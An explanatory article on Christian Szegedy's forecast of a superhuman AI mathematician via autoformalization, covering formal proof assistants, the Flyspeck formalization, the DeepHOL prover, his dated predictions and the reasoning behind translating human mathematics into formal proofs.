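# The prediction of a superhuman AI mathematician through autoformalization

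## What is autoformalization, and where did machine proof stand in 2019?

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics written for people into mathematics that a computer can check. Informal mathematics, the kind written for people, mixes ordinary language with symbols and leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply. Formal mathematics expresses definitions, statements and proofs in an artificial language with fixed rules, so that a program can check every step. People have written formal mathematics by hand for decades, but it still covers only a tiny part of what mathematicians know. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, proposed having a machine do the translation. He expected that machine to surpass human mathematicians within about a decade.

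### One theorem, written twice

Take the fact that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. It looks too obvious to need a proof, but a computer has only the definition of addition to work from. That definition has two clauses: n + 0 is n, and n + (k + 1) is (n + k) + 1. The first clause has the zero on the right and the theorem has it on the left, so there is something to prove. A textbook would put it like this:

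> **Theorem.** For every natural number n, 0 + n = n.
>
> *Proof.* We use induction on n. For n = 0 the claim is 0 + 0 = 0, which holds by definition. Now suppose 0 + k = k. Then 0 + (k + 1) = (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1.

In the language Lean the same theorem can read:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

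The first line, up to the sign `:=`, is the formal statement. Everything after `by` is the formal proof. The command `induction` splits the task into the case n = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. In the first case, both sides are equal by definition, and `rfl` proves it. In the second, `ih` is the assumption that 0 + k = k. The command `rw`, for "rewrite", regroups 0 + (k + 1) as (0 + k) + 1 and then replaces 0 + k with k, which leaves the same expression on both sides.

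Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, as are HOL Light, Isabelle and Coq. The commands in a proof are called tactics. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) introduce Lean with this same theorem in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*. In their description, the user works backward, starting with the statement as a goal. Each tactic turns a goal into goals that are hopefully simpler, and the proof is finished when no goals are left. Many tactics need an earlier theorem, called a premise. The premise here is `Nat.add_assoc`, the rule for moving brackets in a sum.

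Tactics can be large, complicated programs, and these tend to have bugs. Proof assistants guard against such bugs by letting only one small component, the trusted core or kernel, produce theorems. A tactic may search for a proof in any way, but the proof must reduce to elementary steps that pass through the core. *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) puts the core of HOL Light at about 400 lines of code. A bug outside the core can make a good proof fail, but it should not let a false statement become a theorem.

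### The Kepler conjecture and the cost of working by hand

The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74 per cent of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, part text and part computer calculation. Twelve referees worked on it for years until they became exhausted and quit, as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. The full proof appeared in 2006 without the referees' complete certification. By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to check the whole argument with proof assistants, and a collaboration centred on Munich, Pittsburgh and Hanoi finished it in 2014.

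Bansal and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the work had taken over 20 person-years, and Hales himself later estimated it at 20 work years. The result is about half a million lines of code. Much of the time went into the mathematics. When Hales began to spell out the original argument, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and it became manageable again only with a new way of dividing space into cells, which Christian Marchal introduced in 2007. Each week Hales asked himself whether revising the proof or formalizing it would advance the project more, and until shortly before the end he chose to revise.

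A formal proof also needs a library of basic lemmas about every concept it uses, and somebody has to prove them first. John Harrison, the main contributor to HOL Light's libraries, supplied much of the calculus and geometry. Finding a lemma again also took work, because a proof script nearly always has to cite it by its exact name. Hales recorded about ten thousand of his searches. Hales's proof also depends on nearly a thousand inequalities, and checking them by logical rules took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

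The Kepler conjecture was unusually hard to formalize because most formalizers start from a proof that others have already polished, while Hales started from a new one that depended heavily on computers. Formalizing it was also useful, since Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. But even ordinary formalization takes programming skills that few mathematicians want to learn, and Szegedy thought it highly unlikely that people would formalize a significant part of mathematics in the coming decades without much more automation.

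### Translating a statement and translating a proof

"Autoformalization" can refer to two tasks. Szegedy used it for the larger one, turning whole stretches of written mathematics, including proofs, into checked formal text. Other authors often use it only for translating statements.

Translating a written proof into a formal language requires some ability to prove things, because the translator has to fill the gaps in the proof. A proof assistant such as Lean or HOL Light then accepts or rejects the result. A statement is much shorter and has no missing steps, but the proof assistant can't check its translation. It can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the author intended, which the rules of the formal language can't determine.

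The Kepler conjecture shows how much room there is for error. Its formal version concerns a set V of points, the centres of balls of radius 1. It asserts that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

number of points of V within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

The word "density" does not occur, so the reader has to derive it from the inequality. A ball of radius 1 has volume 4π/3 and the spherical container has volume 4πr³/3, so N balls fill a share N/r³ of the container, ignoring the parts that stick out past its edge. Dividing the inequality by r³ shows that this share is at most π/√18 + c/r. As the container grows, c/r approaches zero, leaving π/√18, or about 74 per cent, the density of the cannonball pyramid.

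All of this depends on the definition of a packing, which requires any two distinct points of V to be at least 2 apart. If somebody had typed 3 instead, the balls would be well separated and the inequality would follow from a simple comparison of volumes. Every step of that easy proof would be valid, and HOL Light would certify it under the name `the_kepler_conjecture`.

Hales and colleagues therefore say that somebody must audit a finished formal proof by reading the definitions and checking whether the right theorem was formalized. In their own project, the risk of formalizing the wrong theorem lay in a single statement. The team had proved a classification of certain graphs in Isabelle and needed it in HOL Light, so they translated the statement by hand and assumed it there. Hales calls this hand translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". With automatic translation,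 the same risk applies to every statement produced.

### Early attempts at translation

Szegedy traces the idea to 1961, when John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, suggested that checking mathematical proofs might be among the most interesting and useful applications of computers. Donald Simon wrote a doctoral thesis in 1990 on checking number theory proofs written in natural language. Claus Zinn wrote another in 2004 on understanding informal mathematical discourse, and Szegedy considers it the first thorough study of the subject. In his judgement, none of this work led to even a partially useful system.

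Josef Urban took up the problem in the early 2000s, starting with the reasoning needed to fill the gaps in a written proof. A machine must be able to reason with many known facts to do this, and Urban found them in the library of Mizar, a proof assistant with very broad coverage of mathematics. In 2003 he translated the library into first-order logic, a simpler language that existing automatic provers could read. This made it possible to measure how well a prover performs when thousands of earlier theorems are available and only a handful are relevant. Choosing that handful is called premise selection, and Urban's MaLARea system of 2007 used machine learning to do it.

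Urban then worked with Cezary Kaliszyk and Jiří Vyskočil on parsing informal mathematics. Szegedy (2020), in the slides *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, lists two of their papers: one from 2015 on learning to parse from aligned corpora, which pair informal sentences with their formal counterparts, and one from 2017 on parsing Mizar formulas that had first been put into informal form. Such pairs were scarce, but Flyspeck happened to supply some because Hales's team had given each lemma in the book and its counterpart in the code the same seven-letter label. General-purpose language models were not used for translation until 2022.

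### HOList and DeepHOL

Finding proofs had advanced further than translating them. In 2019 Szegedy's group at Google released HOList, a version of HOL Light that a machine-learning program can operate. Its library had 29,462 theorems, more than 10,000 of them from Flyspeck. DeepHOL, the prover the group built on HOList, did no translation because every statement it attempted was already formal.

DeepHOL uses a neural network to turn a goal into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and to score each of 41 tactics from that embedding. The network also scores how likely each available premise is to be useful for the goal. HOL Light then applies the highest-ranked combinations and returns any new goals. DeepHOL repeats the process on these until one proof attempt has no goals left or time runs out. In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, Bansal, Szegedy and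 colleagues (2019) give the example x + 0 = x, which needs a proof in HOL Light. One tactic, with the principle of induction as its premise, splits the goal into two, and an arithmetic tactic proves both. Most of the difficulty is in choosing premises, because there are about 10,000 to choose from on average at each step, compared with 41 tactics.

The group trained the network by imitation, using proofs that people had written, and by reinforcement learning, in which the prover attempted theorems and the network trained on the attempts that succeeded. They tested the prover on 3,225 held-out theorems, allowing it to use only material that came earlier in the library. HOL Light's built-in automatic prover proved 6.1 per cent. The first DeepHOL proved 32.65 per cent with imitation alone and 38.9 per cent once Bansal and colleagues added reinforcement learning. A later network, which read formulas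 as graphs instead of as strings of symbols, proved about 50 per cent with imitation alone.

Reinforcement learning without any human proofs failed at first. It stuck at 7 per cent, because a prover that finds no new proofs also produces nothing new to train on. Bansal and colleagues got past this by mixing in premises that shared symbols with the goal, with more weight on rare symbols. After each success they removed every premise that the proof could do without, so that the network did not learn from the padding. The rate rose to 56.3 per cent, above imitation. Szegedy presented the results in rounded form in July 2020:

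| Training | Rate in the slides | Rate in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human proofs | 50% | 49.95% |
| Reinforcement learning, no human proofs | 56% | 56.3% |
| Both combined | 60% | 59.9% |
| Both combined, cumulative | 70% | 69.1% |

The last row counts a theorem as proved if any version of the prover proved it at any point during training, so no single version reached 70 per cent. A training run used more than 25 years of processor time over five days.

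Even without human proofs, DeepHOL relied on human mathematics. People had chosen and ordered the statements in the library, breaking hard theorems into small ones. Szegedy acknowledged that most of the proofs found by machine were relatively short, and that the method needed a collection in which many statements had short proofs. One of his slides, which he labelled as cherry-picked, shows a topology theorem that took a person about two dozen lines to prove. DeepHOL proved it with one tactic and five premises, leaving the details to HOL Light's built-in prover. DeepHOL could not use tactics that require the user to supply a new formula, so it could not find many proofs that depend on an invented object or an intermediate claim.

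Szegedy had one piece of evidence that proof length need not be a permanent barrier. Zsolt Zombori and colleagues had trained a system that produced proofs of several thousand steps, though in a limited setting and on artificial exercises of carefully increasing difficulty.

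## Who predicted a superhuman mathematician, and by what year?

Christian Szegedy predicted a superhuman AI mathematician in a paper he drafted in July 2019 and again in an interview in September 2021. Both times he said it was about ten years away, which would mean about 2029 and 2031. The year 2026 comes from a bet with François Chollet, another AI researcher, but there is much less evidence of when Szegedy chose that date or on what terms.

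Szegedy has a doctorate in mathematics and once worked on methods for chip design, but he made his name in computer vision. According to TWIML AI's short biography, *Christian Szegedy*, he is known for discovering adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a neural network misreads them. He is also known for the Inception network for recognising images and for batch normalization, which makes networks easier to train. He turned to automated reasoning in 2016, when he and five others, including Chollet and Josef Urban, wrote DeepMath, a paper on using neural networks for premise selection.

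### The draft of July 2019

In the draft, Szegedy predicted that "in the next decade, we will see machines to surpass humans in general reasoning". He thought the best chance of getting there was to create a "super-human mathematician" first, through autoformalization. Machines had recently learned to do things such as recognise images, play go and discover drugs, but he wrote that each solution was narrow. He also wrote that many people would say human-level general reasoning was decades or even centuries away, if it was possible at all.

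The decade in that sentence is the timeframe for general reasoning, but the mathematician was supposed to come first, so the same deadline applies to it. Ten years from the date of the draft is July 2029. If Szegedy meant the 2020s, the deadline is only a few months later.

Szegedy also used "general reasoning" in a narrow sense, to mean logical reasoning from fully formalized premises, whether about a theorem, a computer program or a physical model. He expected a machine that could learn any area of mathematics to handle any science too, once people had stated that science precisely.

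In the abstract of the same draft, Szegedy promised only a realistic path to "the formalization capabilities of versed human mathematicians" in "the not too far future". Formalizing as well as an experienced mathematician is a lower bar than surpassing people at reasoning, but he expected one to lead to the other. A system close to human level at translation would first check new and existing papers and allow searches of the mathematical literature by meaning. He expected problem solving at a human or superhuman level to emerge "very soon" after that, because he thought translation and proving would improve each other. He did not say how long "very soon" was, or when the first stage would begin.

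He also listed four ways such a system could fail, including a first translator too weak to start the process of improvement. But he gave no probability for any of them or for the forecast as a whole, so readers cannot tell from the draft how confident he was when he wrote "we will see".

### The published paper of 2020

A revised version came out on 17 July 2020 in the proceedings of the Conference on Intelligent Computer Mathematics. Szegedy kept the title and rewrote the abstract:

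| Subject | Draft, July 2019 | Published paper, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the approach | "might be still the most promising path" | "a promising path" |
| What the outline leads to | the formalizing ability of versed human mathematicians | "those goals", meaning general-purpose reasoning in mathematics and computer science |
| Time | "in the not too far future" | none given |
| Consequences | "could have far reaching implications" | "could have far reaching implications" |

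The most important thing Szegedy removed was the date. He also dropped the claim that his path might be the best one, and he no longer compared the result with human mathematicians. The introduction reportedly changed in a similar way, from machines that surpass humans to machines that "rival" them. The draft already included the cautious "could".

The later abstract is more ambitious in one respect, because Szegedy added that the system should ideally teach itself from unlabelled material "with minimum human interaction". Such a system is harder to build than a translator that learns from examples prepared by people. He gave no reason for the changes, but they probably do not reflect a loss of confidence, because a year later he again gave a date in public.

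### The interview of September 2021

In September 2021, Szegedy lectured to a Hungarian research seminar on artificial intelligence and spoke to the magazine Qubit. Qubit titled the resulting article *Tíz éven belül jön a mesterséges matematikus* ("The artificial mathematician is coming within ten years").

When an interviewer asked what mathematicians thought of the project, Szegedy said that 95 per cent of them believed it would not happen in their lifetimes, and certainly not within a decade, while the other 5 per cent found the idea interesting. He thought it would be a reality within ten years. The percentages were his impression of his colleagues' views, and he did not present them as poll results.

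Ten years from the interview is September 2031, about two years later than the deadline in the draft. Szegedy was still predicting ten years, but from a later starting date. This is common in technological forecasting, and it suggests that he used "ten years" as a round figure for "fairly soon" rather than calculating it.

Slow progress did not discourage him, he told Qubit, because the work was still in its infancy and progress of this kind was exponential. Early progress on an exponential curve looks like a series of small steps, he said, and abilities seem to come from nowhere once they reach a level that people find interesting. He pointed to large language models, which could by then do things that would have been very surprising three years earlier. His own group had deleted parts of mathematical statements and trained a model to fill them in, which it did with fairly good accuracy.

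This is a reason to distrust a forecast that extends the last few years in a straight line, but it is not enough to predict a year. That would require knowing how fast the curve rises and how high it has to go, and Szegedy gave neither figure.

### What would count as a superhuman mathematician

The 2019 draft comes closest to a criterion where Szegedy asked whether an AI would ever learn to reason "as well as the best humans in world in most established domains" of mathematics. Taken literally, this describes a machine that equals the best people, while the forecast a few pages earlier is that machines will surpass them. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because mathematicians spend years becoming expert in a few areas, and no one is among the best in most of them. A machine that matched the leading specialists in most areas would already have broader expertise than any individual.

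Szegedy did not consider a system a general reasoner if it produced strong results in only one area, however strong they were. His example was SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula made of true-or-false variables can be true. One of them settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether the positive whole numbers can be coloured in two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. The solver showed that they can't, with a proof that took up 200 terabytes. Szegedy called the proof an extreme demonstration of what SAT solvers can do. Yet a SAT solver can't even verify that a + b = b + a for all whole numbers, because that statement covers infinitely many cases.

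By this standard, a machine could solve a well-known open problem and still fall far short of what Szegedy had predicted. It could also meet the standard without solving any particular problem. Szegedy mentioned the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. He used the conjecture to show that an easily stated claim can defeat the most ingenious mathematicians, and he did not make proving it part of the test. The machine did not have to know every field in advance, as long as it could learn a new one when given time.

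In the draft, Szegedy expected mathematicians to move from solving puzzles to "posing interesting questions" and giving the system general direction. He still held this view in 2021. He said that human partners had helped chess programs when the programs were only slightly better than people, but became a hindrance once the programs were much better. In go, he said, teams of people and computers had played worse than computers alone. He expected computers working alone to become better at solving mathematical problems too, and for a mathematician, using one would be like having a brilliant friend who could be asked anything. People would remain indispensable for deciding which problems to solve and how to apply the answers.

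Szegedy did not say which domains count as established, how many of them make up "most", or who should judge. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it fulfilled the prediction.

### The experts who said 2060

Qubit compared Szegedy's date with a much later one from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They sent their questions to machine learning researchers in 2016, and 352 replied. One question was when a machine would be able to routinely and autonomously come up with theorems fit for the top mathematics journals and prove them. The median answer was about 2060. According to Qubit, Szegedy said in his lecture that he expected this in the coming decade, nearly thirty years sooner.

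Szegedy knew of the disagreement, since he cites the survey in his 2020 paper. Grace and colleagues asked respondents for the year by which they saw an even chance of success, while Szegedy named a period within which he expected it and gave no odds, so the real gap could be somewhat larger or smaller than the difference between the dates. The survey respondents were specialists in machine learning, not in mathematics or proof assistants, and probably few had thought hard about how a machine might write publishable theorems.

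The milestones also differ. A machine that has to find its own theorems must judge what is worth proving, a task Szegedy wanted to leave to people. A system could meet his 2019 criterion but miss the survey's if it proved whatever mathematicians gave it and never proposed anything of interest. A system that steadily produced publishable theorems in only one narrow field could meet the survey's criterion but miss his. Either Szegedy went further in the lecture than in his writing, or Qubit matched his forecast to a milestone he had not chosen. The second explanation is more likely, though not certain, because he again left the choice of problems to people in the interview.

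### Where the year 2026 comes from

Szegedy later left Google and became a founding scientist of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He then left xAI to work on formal mathematics, first as chief scientist of Morph Labs and then at Math, Inc. The notes to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), an interview from his time at Morph, mention his predictions for reaching superintelligence but give no year. They also describe models that surpass human scientists "in specialized domains", a more modest result than the one described in the draft.

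In their notes to *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026), the 4 May 2026 episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, hosts Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush mention Szegedy's bet with Chollet that AI will reach "superhuman mathematician level by 2026". Chollet is best known for ARC, a set of puzzles that test whether an AI can deal with unfamiliar problems. He and Szegedy had worked together on DeepMath, and Szegedy thanked him in the 2020 paper as a close collaborator.

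The wording is the hosts', not Szegedy's. They do not say when the two men made the bet, what the stakes were or what would decide the winner. "By 2026" could mean before the year began or before it ended, but the second reading fits the episode better. According to the timeline in the notes, the conversation turned from the bet to what was still missing, which was better verification and a much larger library of formalized mathematics. Szegedy therefore seems to have thought in May 2026 that work remained.

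Without a dated statement in Szegedy's own words, it is impossible to say when he settled on 2026. If he made the bet after the Qubit interview, he had moved his forecast about five years earlier, which was a real change of mind, unlike the shift from 2029 to 2031. The 2026 date is stricter than his earlier forecasts but consistent with them, because a machine that arrives in 2026 also arrives within ten years of 2019 and of 2021. If he loses the bet, the earlier forecasts remain open until about 2029 and 2031.

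Coverage in the general press mentioned the prediction without giving a target year. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) paraphrased Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying that the result showed the potential of language models to "eventually" reach the "supermathematician" that Szegedy had "warned about half a decade ago". The interval fits the statements of 2019 and 2021, but "warned" is inaccurate because Szegedy was proposing to build such a system and looked forward to it. The word "eventually" implies that the supermathematician had still not arrived with five months of 2026 left.

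### Whose forecast it was

Szegedy was the sole author of both the draft and the published paper, and in the interview he gave the ten years as his own opinion. He worked with many people on these problems. Markus Rabe helped to build HOList and DeepHOL, and Yuhuai Wu later worked with Szegedy on translation by language models. Urban had been working towards machine translation of mathematics for well over a decade before the draft, and Stanislas Polu led comparable work on theorem proving at OpenAI. In his acknowledgements, Szegedy thanked Rabe for contributing to the goals he had sketched, and Urban for pioneering work and for sharing his vision. The acknowledgements and joint papers don't show that any of these researchers expected a superhuman mathematician by 2029 or any other year.

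The table lists the dated statements, with the survey for comparison. The wording from 2021 is a translation from Hungarian.

| Date | Speaker | Wording | Criterion | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, published 2018 | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Median estimate of an even chance | Routinely proves theorems fit for top journals and finds the theorems itself | About 2060 |
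| July 2019 | Szegedy, draft | "in the next decade" | Surpasses humans in general reasoning; as good as the best people in most established domains of mathematics | 2029 |
| July 2020 | Szegedy, published paper | "a promising path" | General-purpose reasoning in all domains of mathematics and computer science | None |
| September 2021 | Szegedy, in Qubit | "within ten years" | Solves problems without human help, while people choose the problems | 2031 |
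| May 2026, date of the bet unknown | Hosts of The Information Bottleneck, on Szegedy's bet | "by 2026" | "superhuman mathematician level", with no definition | 2026 |

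## Why was translating human mathematics thought to be the missing step?

By 2019 Szegedy expected better neural networks to go on improving automatic provers, but he thought the provers would run short of problems to learn from. Mathematicians had written down an enormous number of problems in a form that no prover could read, so he wanted a machine to translate them. In the introduction to the published paper, Szegedy (2020) called autoformalization "the fastest path" to general reasoning. The 2019 draft contains the full argument, which comes down to five premises:

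1. All reasoning about precisely specified things is mathematical, so a machine that can learn any area of mathematics is a general reasoner.
2. Such a machine needs a large and varied supply of formal problems, and the existing formal libraries are too small to provide one.
3. The machine can't simply invent its problems, because nobody knows how to define which statements are interesting.
4. The problems must therefore come from human mathematics, which is nearly all informal.
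5. Learning to translate and to prove together is easier than learning either alone, because progress in one produces training data for the other.

### Mathematics as general reasoning

Szegedy counts everything that people can specify precisely as mathematics, and he suggests that "precisely" means that a computer program could express it. He adds that essentially every mathematical statement comes down to whether some program ever stops. For any statement, a program could list all possible formal proofs, shortest first, and stop only if it finds a proof of that statement. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide which programs stop, so no mechanical test can settle every mathematical question. A reasoner therefore has to search for proofs effectively.

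The logical part of this premise is easy to accept, since a proof that a chip divides correctly follows the same rules as a proof about prime numbers. But skill at one may not carry over to the other. Szegedy himself describes mathematics as a collection of loosely connected fields, each with its own kinds of proof and intuitions. If years of studying algebra do little to improve someone's geometry, learning mathematics may not prepare a machine for software or physics.

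Later evidence is mildly encouraging. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which models that do well in mathematics also do well in programming and other tests of reasoning. This is weak support, because bigger and better-trained models tend to do better at everything. The paper also cites a more direct 2025 experiment by Pang and colleagues, in which a first stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone gave a model habits of reasoning that improved its results in other subjects.

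The premise covers only reasoning from assumptions that somebody has already formalized, and formalizing them is often the hard part in practice. Min and colleagues point out that when engineers verify hardware, mature tools usually handle the proofs, while writing the formal specification holds up the work. Szegedy saw this difficulty and included translation partly because people would otherwise have to formalize each new field by hand before the machine could do anything there.

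### Too few formal theorems

Szegedy surveyed the main formal libraries as they stood in mid-2019:

| Proof assistant | Theorems in its library | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Coq | Over 70,000 in CoqGym, a collection for machine learning | Used for the four-colour theorem |
| Mizar | Close to 60,000 | The most diverse library, in development since 1973 |
| HOL Light | About 30,000 | Includes the proof of the Kepler conjecture |
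| Metamath | Over 23,000 | Very simple rules and no tactics |
| HOL4 | About 10,000 | Logic similar to HOL Light's |
| Isabelle | Tens of thousands | Logic similar to HOL Light's |
| Lean | No significant library yet | Gaining popularity |

The five exact or nearly exact figures add up to about 193,000, but no prover could simply train on all the libraries combined. They use different languages and sometimes different logics, and they overlap, since each needs its own basic facts about numbers and sets.

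A library can also yield far more training examples than it has theorems. Szegedy noted that a single command in a proof script can stand for many elementary steps, each of which produces another true formula. A program can make still more by renaming variables or rewriting part of a formula with a known equation. He conceded that such methods could reduce the diversity of the material. The real shortage was of variety, because a prover can't learn topology from even a million variations on the laws of addition.

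AI provers needed new formal statements more than human proofs. DeepHOL had done better without human proofs than by imitating them, but people had written every statement it practised on. New statements would therefore have helped a prover even if they came without proofs. Researchers also needed them for testing, because they couldn't measure general mathematical ability without formal problems from many fields.

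Formal mathematics is still in short supply. Min and colleagues say that progress in proving still depends closely on large, high-quality formal corpora, and they note that Mathlib, Lean's main library, lacks some standard undergraduate mathematics.

### The interestingness problem

A computer can generate true statements forever without reaching anything a mathematician would want to know. For example, from x + y = y + x it can derive a + 1 = 1 + a, then a + 2 = 2 + a, and so on. To avoid this, it would need a measure of which true statements are worth exploring, and the interestingness problem is that nobody has one.

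Simple measures of how interesting a statement is don't work. Preferring short statements favors trivial ones such as a + 1 = 1 + a, while preferring statements with long proofs favors huge calculations, such as the product of two particular thousand-digit numbers. Szegedy was also pessimistic because interest depends on context and changes over time. Results that seemed interesting a century ago may look trivial today, and mathematicians can't tell in advance whether an area will have applications or help explain another one.

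Others have run into the same difficulty. In the comments on the blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, Peter Shor, who discovered the best-known quantum algorithm, wrote that he was trying to work out how to define "good taste". Another commenter, Daniele Corradetti, proposed a list that included simplicity, non-triviality, generality and the ability to connect different areas. He thought a machine would have to learn these values from a large number of mathematicians. Szegedy had reached much the same conclusion, telling Qubit that "discover mathematics" was not a well-defined task and that the safest course was to have the machine understand what people find interesting.

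Even a machine with a good measure of its own might be of little use to people. In his 2020 slides, Szegedy warned that the mathematics it generated would be "alien to us". If it built theory upon theory from concepts that no person had named, mathematicians would struggle to ask it questions or judge its answers.

The weak point of this premise is that a practice problem doesn't have to be interesting. Zombori's system, for example, had learned to write long proofs from artificial exercises. If such exercises could teach general skills, a machine wouldn't need a definition of interestingness until it had to choose research topics. Nobody had shown in 2019 that they could, but Szegedy's argument doesn't rule it out. He also accepted that a machine might learn without human mathematics if someone found a concise definition of interestingness.

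### What Szegedy took from AlphaZero

Szegedy rejected the idea of an AlphaZero of mathematics that would start from the axioms and teach itself everything else through self-play. One of the slides reads, "Math cannot be done via self-play unless the interestingness problem is solved".

AlphaZero, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and go without studying any human games. Its neural network takes a position, proposes promising moves and estimates who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations, concentrating on the moves that look best. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network trains on those moves and on the results of the games. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. In a few days, as Szegedy put it, the program rediscovered what had taken human players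 centuries to discover, and it stored its knowledge of go in fewer than 50 million numbers.

He listed four ways in which mathematics differs from such games:

| | Go | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | The machine plays itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate | There is no opponent, and the machine has to decide what to explore |
| Choices at each step | At most 361 points on the board | Any earlier theorem might help, and the number keeps growing |
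| Reward | Nearly every game has a winner | It is hard to tell how good a failed proof attempt was |
| Range of knowledge | All players need much the same knowledge, because they must be able to answer any move | The fields are loosely connected, and it takes many experts to cover them |

Because of the last difference, he wrote that learning the reasoning skills for all interesting mathematics might be "much harder, if not impossible", even though he predicts a superhuman mathematician within a decade in the same paper.

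He proposed that a prover could improve as AlphaZero had, using search guided by a neural network and learning from its own attempts, so that human skill would not limit what it could learn. He suggested that Monte Carlo tree search might become the method of choice for automated reasoning, since other researchers had already tried it in simpler provers. DeepHOL's results suggested that a prover could learn from its own attempts even with many premises to choose from and no reward for failed attempts.

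Human mathematics would replace the opponent in self-play as the source of practice. It contains problems at every level, from school exercises to research, but it doesn't adjust to the learner as an opponent does. The problems still have to be put in a useful order, and Szegedy thought that finding one might be crucial.

### Problems from the literature

Szegedy called using all human mathematics "the safest option", which is weaker than calling it the only one. Its great advantage is that mathematicians have spent centuries deciding which questions deserve attention, and have published the results. Min and colleagues made the same point in 2026, arguing that a prover needs a formal statement as its goal, and that people care only about statements that matter to mathematicians or have practical consequences, such as the correctness of an operating system. They called autoformalization "the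 fuel of theorem proving" because it produces those statements.

Continuing to translate by hand was another option, but Szegedy objects in the slides that it is slow, requires experts in each field, and produces results that are hard to check against the original text. The 20 person-years spent on the Kepler conjecture suggest that people could only ever translate a small part of the literature this way.

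Reading the literature is hard for a machine because mathematical papers are much less formal than they look. Szegedy told Qubit that they are full of huge logical leaps and that a reader may need an hour to understand two sentences. In the draft, he describes papers that leave their basic definitions to a textbook or use one symbol in several slightly different senses. Others contain errors that an experienced reader would notice at once.

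A translated statement also needs formal definitions of everything it mentions. To formalize the Pythagorean theorem, Min and colleagues explain, one must first state axioms for points and for basic relations such as lying on the same side of a line, then define angles and triangles, and then add the notation and lemmas the proof uses. Human mathematics can therefore supply problems only in areas where the definitions already exist or where the machine can write them itself. Szegedy expected the machine would sometimes have to write new definitions to match a paper. This makes the task much larger than translating theorems one by one.

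### Learning to translate and prove together

Szegedy argued that formal reasoning and translation would be easier to learn together than either would be alone. A better prover can fill larger gaps in a written argument, so it can confirm more translations, and a better translator gives the prover more statements to practise on. He acknowledged that combining two unsolved problems looks like a poor plan. Formal reasoning was already hard, and he would have preferred to avoid translation, which seemed even harder to engineer.

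A small example shows how a prover can help a translator. Suppose that a textbook says that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor, and that the translator offers three formal versions:

- *Every positive whole number has a prime factor.* The prover refutes this, because 1 has none.
- *Every whole number greater than 1 has a factor.* The prover needs only one step, because every number divides itself. A textbook would hardly bother to state this, so the translator has probably lost a word.
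- *Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor.* The prover finds a proof, but it has to use induction.

The third version is the best candidate because it is true without being trivial. The translator can learn from it, and the prover can use it later as a theorem, without a person having to mark the answers.

The method works only for theorems that the prover can settle. If a statement is too hard, the prover can't distinguish a correct translation from a false one, and the translator learns nothing. The machine therefore needs plenty of theorems just beyond its current ability at every stage. The method can also accept a mistranslation that happens to be true and moderately hard to prove. If the translator trains on many of these, it gets worse.

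Szegedy recognised both dangers and designed his system to avoid relying on direct translation. He had no experiment showing that translating and proving would improve each other. The nearest precedent was translation between human languages, which programs had learned from separate collections of text without matching pairs of sentences. But he warned that formal mathematics differs from written mathematics far more than one human language differs from another, and that a small error can make a formal translation useless. Of the five premises, this was the most important to his timetable and had the least evidence.

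### The assumption behind the argument

Szegedy's argument needs a reason for the machine to reason in a formal language, and none of the five premises provides one. The machine could instead read informal problems and write informal proofs, as people do. The argument works only if a machine has no reliable way to tell good reasoning from bad in informal text.

Szegedy comes closest to saying this in a passage about a machine that learns to write programs from English descriptions. If a program does what its description asks, the machine can already translate, but otherwise it has "no clear learning signal", because the English text alone can't show that the program is wrong. Somebody would have to supply many correct programs. In mathematics, a proof assistant can provide part of the missing signal because it automatically accepts or rejects every proof.

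This assumption was reasonable in 2019. Reinforcement learning encourages whatever earns a reward, so a checker that sometimes accepts bad proofs will train a machine to write bad proofs that look convincing. People could not have checked millions of attempts, since twelve referees had failed to certify a single proof, that of the Kepler conjecture. Proof assistants were the only available checkers that were both fast and strict, and DeepHOL had just learned from one.

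Language models were also much weaker then. Szegedy lists GPT-2, a leading text generator of the time, as having 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion, and he estimated that training it took about a hundred times as much computation as training GPT-2. In the draft, he could still write that autoformalization would be "the first demonstration that natural language is a feasible communication medium for computers".

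He also preferred formal proofs because people could trust them. If a machine learned mathematics in its own language, he told Qubit, people would just have to believe it. A formal proof might have trillions of steps, but a program of about a thousand lines could check it, and ten people could independently write that program in ten different ways. This argument doesn't depend on how the machine learned to reason, so it would still hold if the assumption about learning turned out to be wrong.

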